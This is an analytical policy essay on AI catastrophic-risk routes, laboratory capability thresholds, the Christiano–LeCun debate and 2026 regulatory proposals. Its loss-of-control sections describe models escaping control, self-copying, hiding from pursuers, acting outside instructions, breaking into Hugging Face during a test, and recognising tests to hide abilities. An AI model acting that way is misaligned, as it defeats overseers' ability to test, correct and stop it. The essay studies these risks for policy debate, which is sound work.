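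Developers who build better coding agents will likely also make them better at hacking, and they can't easily avoid it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

Safeguards on the leading models also protect people only until somebody releases an equally capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber skills. By 2026 AISI had found a narrower gap, though it warned that open models might not repeat the recent jumps. If open models trailed GPT-6 Astra by six to ten months, one of similar ability would appear between March and July 2027.

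### Biological weapons

A language model wouldn't need physical skill to help make a biological weapon, because a person could do the laboratory work. The model would need to know a great deal of biology, give instructions that the person could follow and help when something went wrong, but it wouldn't need general intelligence.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This evidence is weaker than the cyber results, because failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed also dates from before December 2025, and models were much less capable then.

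The main uncertainty is how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice must get through five stages, with a 10% chance of passing each. The overall chance of success is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the chance to 50% at the two stages that depend on knowledge, the overall chance rises 25-fold to 1 in 4,000, but the remaining stages still stop nearly everyone. If the model raised the chance to 50% at all five stages, the overall chance would be 1 in 32.

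So a model could make an attack many times more likely to succeed and still leave any one attempt very likely to fail. The overall risk would then depend heavily on how many people try. It would also depend on whether a model's advice can replace laboratory experience, because people learn much through practice that they never write down. The limits of text that LeCun describes might reduce the risk here, although a model that can answer questions after every failure might partly make up for them.

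A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon is harder to test directly than its ability to attack computers. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can responsibly ask a novice to make a weapon. Evaluators have to use safer tasks and judge how well the results apply to the real one. The difficulty of testing also slows models' progress in biology, since a program can check an attack on a computer within seconds but most biology experiments take days or weeks.

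### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This route requires the most capable system. A criminal who uses a model can make up for its weaknesses, but a system that has escaped control has to keep operating without that help while people try to stop it. It would probably need most of the capabilities in the table at once.

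In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. That judgment is now harder to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected network unaided, and METR's latest results suggest that the best models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which is part of strategic awareness. This makes the other evidence less reliable, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it or hide what it can do.

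Developers and AISI reported several cases during 2026 in which models acted outside their instructions.

It is much less clear whether any model could keep itself running against determined opposition. It would have to find computers and money, hide from people looking for it, and keep recovering from setbacks for months. It would also need a reason to do all this. A model might break a rule to finish a task without having a goal that outlasts the task. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a permanent goal, but a system without one would have less reason to hold on to any power it gained.

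General intelligence would also help most here. If a system were excellent at hacking but could do little else, someone might stop it by disconnecting a building. It would do better if it could predict how people would react, persuade some of them to help and change its plan when others refused. These abilities fall short of being able to do every job, but they are much broader than what either kind of misuse requires.

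An AI system could copy itself, earn money and hire people over the internet without any physical skill. But without capable robots, it would depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, which would give it a reason to keep them alive and working. Those people could still lose control to the system. Slow progress in robotics is therefore better evidence against extinction than against other extreme outcomes, such as loss of control.

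### How laboratories set thresholds

Leading developers turn lists like Shevlane's into commitments. For each capability they choose, they describe the level at which it could contribute to severe harm and the protections they will put in place when a model reaches that level. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Lawmakers could also use these definitions to specify when legal requirements take effect.

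OpenAI's highest rating is "Critical". A model meets OpenAI's definition for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch in November. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating for both Astra models.

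The results fit the part of OpenAI's definition about attacks from a general goal, since the models received a goal but no plan. They are weaker evidence about attacks on critical systems in the real world, and Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, suggest a limit there. Meeting either part of the definition is enough for the rating. The model was still released, with the rating determining how strong its safeguards and security had to be, so much now depends on whether those safeguards work.

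Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

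Faster research can do harm only indirectly, by producing other dangerous capabilities before developers and governments are ready. If a company tests its models every three months and progress doubles in speed, each test has to cover what used to be six months of improvement. Evidence of a speedup is also harder for outsiders to check than the results of a cyber test, and expectations about future models are partly opinion.

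Neither threshold requires AGI, which is a strength because the cyber and biology routes to extreme risk need little general intelligence. But thresholds that each cover a single capability can miss a dangerous combination, such as fairly good hacking with excellent deception.

### Christiano and LeCun

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thinks loss of control could come very soon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply a chance of takeover well above 30% once superintelligence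 exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts Christiano's overall estimate at a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as possible.

Christiano, who has recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, expects the danger to come from automating AI research. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, AI's clumsiness with physical objects is not a reason for comfort, as many people believe it is. The cyber results make part of his argument plausible, because a model can practise programming and hacking millions of times inside a data centre and these skills work just as well outside it.

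It is less plausible for skills that depend on how people behave. People need practice to get good at most things, and AI companies have no records of much of what a politician or a general learns on the job. A model that learned more efficiently would still need something to learn from. Christiano answers that a superintelligence would learn well from real-world experience, so it wouldn't need to have practised everything beforehand. He may be right, but his answer, like Kokotajlo's forecast, requires automated researchers to find a better way for models to learn first, unless a system could win without one.

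The system would also have to turn its capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this, but hacking and persuasion are ways to gain power without permission.

LeCun rejects the whole scenario. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In May 2026 he said that extinction fears were "extremely destructive" because some school students had become depressed after reading about them (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). The students' distress is a good reason to discuss the risk carefully, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

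*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October interview with Fortune in which LeCun gave a more relevant argument. He said he didn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents, which he called "totally preventable" and blamed on poor oversight and badly designed test environments. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

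He is probably right that better containment would have prevented much of the trouble. But if the agents really were following their instructions, that is hardly reassuring, because it would mean that skilled developers gave orders whose consequences they didn't foresee and a capable model carried them out anyway. Containment also has to improve as models get better at breaking into systems, and the best model has now beaten AISI's hardest network.

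LeCun also argues that developers can build goals and guardrails into an AI system, in addition to containing it. His 2022 design looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. If developers assigned a very high cost to harming someone, the system would reject any action it predicted would do so. This is attractive because the system would check every plan against an explicit rule, whereas a language model learns restraint from examples.

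The check depends on both an accurate prediction and a well-written rule. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidate actions before each movement. Suppose a similar planner wrongly predicted that one harmful action in a thousand was harmless. If all 8,000 candidates were harmful, about eight would get past the guardrail, and the search would pick the one that best served its goal. In practice most candidates would be safe, but a powerful search can still find the rare errors that make a bad plan look good. Writing the rule may be harder still. V-JEPA 2-AC takes its goals as photographs, which can specify the position of a cup but not honesty or respect for human control.

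LeCun's programme could also make his own reassurance less convincing, because his confidence about current models rests partly on how poorly they plan. A good world model would help a system avoid accidents, but one broad enough to cover people and institutions would also help the system meet Carlsmith's conditions for planning and strategic awareness. If AMI Labs succeeded in building one, safety would depend much more on the guardrails.

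Christiano is far less confident that anyone knows how to build such controls. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the best hope is for AI systems to work out a solution while improving themselves.

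## How the answers bear on the strictness of regulation

LeCun defended his confidence in public long before the incidents of 2026. In June 2023, at a Toronto event in the Munk Debates series, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI research and development does not pose an existential threat. Their opponents were the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

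The debaters disagreed largely about the technology. LeCun said language models were nowhere near human intelligence, and that engineers would make their successors safe step by step, as they had with jet engines. Mitchell called the disaster scenarios speculative and worried that they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Bengio thought machines might match people within a couple of decades or much sooner, and that nobody knew how to control such a machine. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won with little more than a third of the votes because the series scores a debate by the shift in votes.

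A year later the same argument arose in California's legislature over SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Bengio supported the bill. LeCun, OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in Congress, complained that it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks.

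Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he didn't dismiss the dangers. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Anyone who thinks size alone won't produce the most capable systems has reason to take this objection seriously. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would have under the vetoed bill.

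### Regulating uses, or acting before certainty

LeCun wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave research alone. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", and that the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has compared such rules to an attempt in 1925 to make transatlantic jets safe, when nobody could have written useful rules because the jet engine didn't exist.

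He also argues that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose tool. If the law made developers liable for whatever other people built with their models, they would stop publishing them, and a few companies would control a technology that everyone depends on. The regulators who already check medical devices and cars could also check the AI inside them.

The comparison with jets suits machines that need a new paradigm, but it is poorly suited to hacking, because systems that can break into a hardened network already exist and evaluators can test them. Rules on use also require a user whom the law can reach. Criminals will ignore such rules, and when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody had used it outside the laboratory.

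Bengio argues that governments should take precautions before the science is settled, in proportion to what could go wrong. His reasons are that experts disagree about when dangerous systems might arrive, some of the possible harms are irreversible, and governments need years to write laws and train inspectors. He has to assume only that the chance of a catastrophe is too high to ignore, not that scaling is enough to reach general intelligence. That leaves open how high is too high and how burdensome a precaution may be.

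### The same forecast, different laws

Someone can doubt how far current techniques will go and still favor strict regulation, as Gary Marcus does. He has doubted language models for as long as almost anyone, but in May 2023 he asked the US Senate to require a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and he later supported SB 1047. His doubts are part of his reason, because an unreliable system that millions of people use can do a lot of harm without being intelligent.

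OpenAI took the opposite combination of positions in 2024. It opposed SB 1047 in August, arguing that the federal government should set such rules, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. By September 2026, the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", which Schiff (2026) welcomed in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Companies also have commercial reasons for their positions on laws, and these can change faster than their forecasts about AI.

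Several other beliefs affect what people want from the law:

- **Open models.** A developer can't recall a model once anyone can download it, but open release also lets outsiders study the model and build on it without permission.
- **Concentration of power.** A licence that only five companies can afford would entrench those five. But without any rules, whichever company automates research first might gain far more power than a licence could give it.
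- **Rivalry with China.** CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, contrasts the Biden administration's focus on safety with the Trump administration's focus on winning a global race. People who expect AI to be decisive can draw either conclusion, depending on whether they fear the technology or the rival more.
- **Trust in government.** An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one for political reasons, or approve a dangerous one because a favoured company made it.

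Someone could change their mind about scaling and still hold all four of these beliefs, so much of their view on regulation could stay the same.

### A simple decision rule

A rough calculation shows where a forecast matters. Suppose a set of rules costs *C*, including the benefits that people lose or get later, and averts a share *r* of a harm *H* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. On average the rules save *p* × *r* × *H*, so they are worth having when

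p > C / (rH)

*H* is $10 trillion for a catastrophe that kills a million people, at $10 million per life, which is roughly the value US agencies use in such calculations. The other figures in the table are invented and cover ten years.

| | Audits and incident reports | A long pause in frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, *C* | $20 billion | $2 trillion |
| Share of harm averted, *r* | 10% | 50% |
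| Probability above which the rules pay | 2% | 40% |

With these figures, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 3% should both want the audits and reject the pause, even if they disagree about scaling. A forecast matters most when it moves someone's estimate across the threshold at which a policy becomes worthwhile, and that threshold is low for cheap measures.

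The other beliefs mostly change *r* and *C*. If rival countries ignored the pause and it averted only 10% of the harm, its threshold would be 200%, so it could never be worthwhile. Distrust of the officials in charge would also lower *r*, and fear of a monopoly would raise *C*.

*H* matters even more. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the same valuation would make *H* $80,000 trillion, and the pause would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Few people can forecast precisely enough to say whether the true probability is above or below that. With *H* this large, the result depends mainly on how the formula's user values extinction.

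It also leaves out time. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the danger was real, and that there is a 90% chance it isn't. Waiting would save an average of $18 billion, which is 90% of the audits' $20 billion cost. But it would also give up a year of the audits' protection, which is worth $1 trillion times the chance of a catastrophe in that year. Waiting is therefore better unless that chance is above 1.8%.

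That example overstates the value of delay, because a year's evidence rarely settles anything in this field. Audits and incident reports also produce some of the evidence that lawmakers would be waiting for, a benefit the formula leaves out. And a legislature can repeal a bad law, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic or take back a model that has spread across the internet. But repeal may meet resistance from companies that have paid to comply with the law and want to keep it because it keeps out new competitors.

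### Which mistake costs more

Sarma and colleagues describe two possible mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, dangerous capabilities could be in use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway.

The opposite mistake is harder to see, because "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". Poor rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and hold back AI tools that defenders need. Sarma and colleagues also warn that an appeal to the unequal harms of the two mistakes can justify almost any precaution if pushed far enough, as happens in the formula when *H* covers everyone alive.

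They recommend measures, such as building expertise inside government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, that would be useful whether advanced AI came in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different paradigm. This is good advice about what to do first, but it offers little guidance on a pause, which would have serious drawbacks if the danger is distant. On security, however, they say policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond when a capability has been demonstrated, before anyone sells it. Changes to unemployment insurance and retraining can wait for evidence from the labour market, provided that governments set up the means to make them beforehand.

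### Computation thresholds

Every AI law must define which systems it covers, and the definition often reflects a theory of how AI progresses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, so the European threshold is about 17 times higher and California's is about 170 times higher. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also require government testing above a computation threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

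These thresholds treat computation as a proxy for danger, which comes close to writing the scaling hypothesis into law. Their great practical advantage is that a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much computation it will take, and can't easily disguise a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

But a fixed computation threshold corresponds to more capable models every year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. AI-run research would shorten that period. If algorithms improved 3.2 times as fast, enough to double the overall pace of progress, the same tenfold fall would take about eight months, which would leave a legislature hardly any time to hold hearings on a new threshold.

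A system with a new architecture could fall below the computation threshold. If LeCun or Sutton is right about how much better machines could learn, the first system to learn as efficiently as a person might need far less computation than today's models. California's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are still doing research, so those duties would probably not apply to them even if one of them succeeded. The European law partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do.

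Using more computation when a model runs raises a similar problem, because it can make the model more capable without adding to the training computation counted under the law.

### Tested capability

A law can instead apply when a system shows a dangerous ability. This works much better if the paradigm changes, because a system that breaks into a test network has shown such an ability whether it is a transformer, a JEPA or a program that a machine discovered.

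Such a law depends on somebody having the right test and enough people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that one proposed requirement for tests before release would bind only as far as the capacity of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allowed. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and two models beat it. A new architecture would make testing harder, because it might have abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

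People also disagree about who should run the tests. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Its argument is persuasive for now, because a market of verifiers would take time to build and firms competing for a developer's business would have some reason to be lenient. But a single agency might fall behind if a new paradigm let dozens of companies reach the frontier.

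Sarma and colleagues doubt that a tripwire can work automatically. Models have passed professional exams and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically in response. They still propose that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or when it has largely automated more than half of AI research. The first condition may be met soon. If GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks on METR's tests and time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will be able to do two-week tasks a few months later, though at a 50% success rate. A government that had promised to reconsider its assumptions at that point would need to start soon.

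### Use inside the laboratory

Many rules take effect when a company releases a model. That made sense when models were only products. But if a developer's best model is most important for helping to build the next one, it might affect the public through that later model even if it is never released itself.

The European law mostly concerns models that companies put on the market. SB 53 goes slightly further. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but this reporting doesn't itself prevent dangerous uses.

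Stronger rules would require testing before internal use, or require that people be in charge of important research decisions. These rules fit recursive self-improvement best of all the types. They would do less about a breakthrough at a small company that regulators weren't watching. They would also be intrusive, because inspectors would see the commercial secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

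A limit on the speed of progress would be harder still to enforce. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on reasonable choices in the analysis. If the legal limit were a twofold acceleration, Anthropic and its regulator could use defensible calculations to reach opposite conclusions about whether the company had complied. A rule about who approves an experiment, or how many chips AI agents may use without supervision, would be easier to check.

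### Pauses and bans

Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. According to the article's title, the ban would criminalise today's AI. Any such definition will cover ordinary products if it is broad, and may not apply until the dangerous system exists if it is narrow. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement.

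A pause is easiest to enforce if the optimists about scaling are right, because progress would then need very large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. If progress instead depends on a new idea that a small group could test on modest hardware, a government would have to police research. So the people most sceptical of current techniques have a good technical argument against a pause, whatever they think of the danger.

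AI-run research would weaken a pause that covered only large training runs, because developers could keep looking for better algorithms. At the usual threefold yearly improvement, after a year's pause the same chips could do what previously took three times as many, and faster research would increase that gain. A pause that also covered automated research would avoid this but would require inspectors inside the laboratories.

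Companies can also pause voluntarily. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and stopped training its most capable models. But neither company could make its rivals follow. If one company stops while others continue, it gives up some of its lead and most of the danger remains.

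Some lawmakers want a way to stop a particular model instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The requirement could apply to any architecture and would cost little. But a switch works only on computers the developer controls, so it couldn't stop a model that had been downloaded or had copied itself elsewhere.

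### The proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Main difference | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Bill, not law |
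| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Announced 3 December, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Tests before internal use, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft, 2 December |

All three rely mainly on evaluation, so they should hold up fairly well if a new architecture emerges. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest because it also addresses AI-run research. CAISI could require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or of the resources it puts into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover a case like the one involving Hugging Face.

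SAFE's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three proposals would override stricter state rules. By contrast, the draft Great American AI Act from earlier in the year included a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

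Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency stop orders would come almost at once. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months, so if models can now complete tasks that take one working week, their successors could complete tasks that take 32. The trend may well slow before then. But a law meant to control the pace of AI research would be unable to do so for its first year and a half, when Kokotajlo and Christiano expect such control to matter most.

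Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

The White House has moved faster without legislation. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump signed an accord on frontier safety with leading AI executives on 29 September, having called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. His administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licences as a formal version of what the administration already does. Trump still opposed strict regulation in principle, but after a summer of incidents he had ended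 up with something close to it, even though experts had not agreed about scaling.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. No country has yet agreed to the compact, and AISI still has to publish the standards for discussion.

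The guardrails specify results rather than techniques, so they would still apply however developers build AI, but they leave the hardest decisions to the standards. On the day Burnham announced the plan, AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took the first guardrail literally would have to stop developers from building such systems until that proof existed, while a government that read it loosely could sign the compact and change very little.
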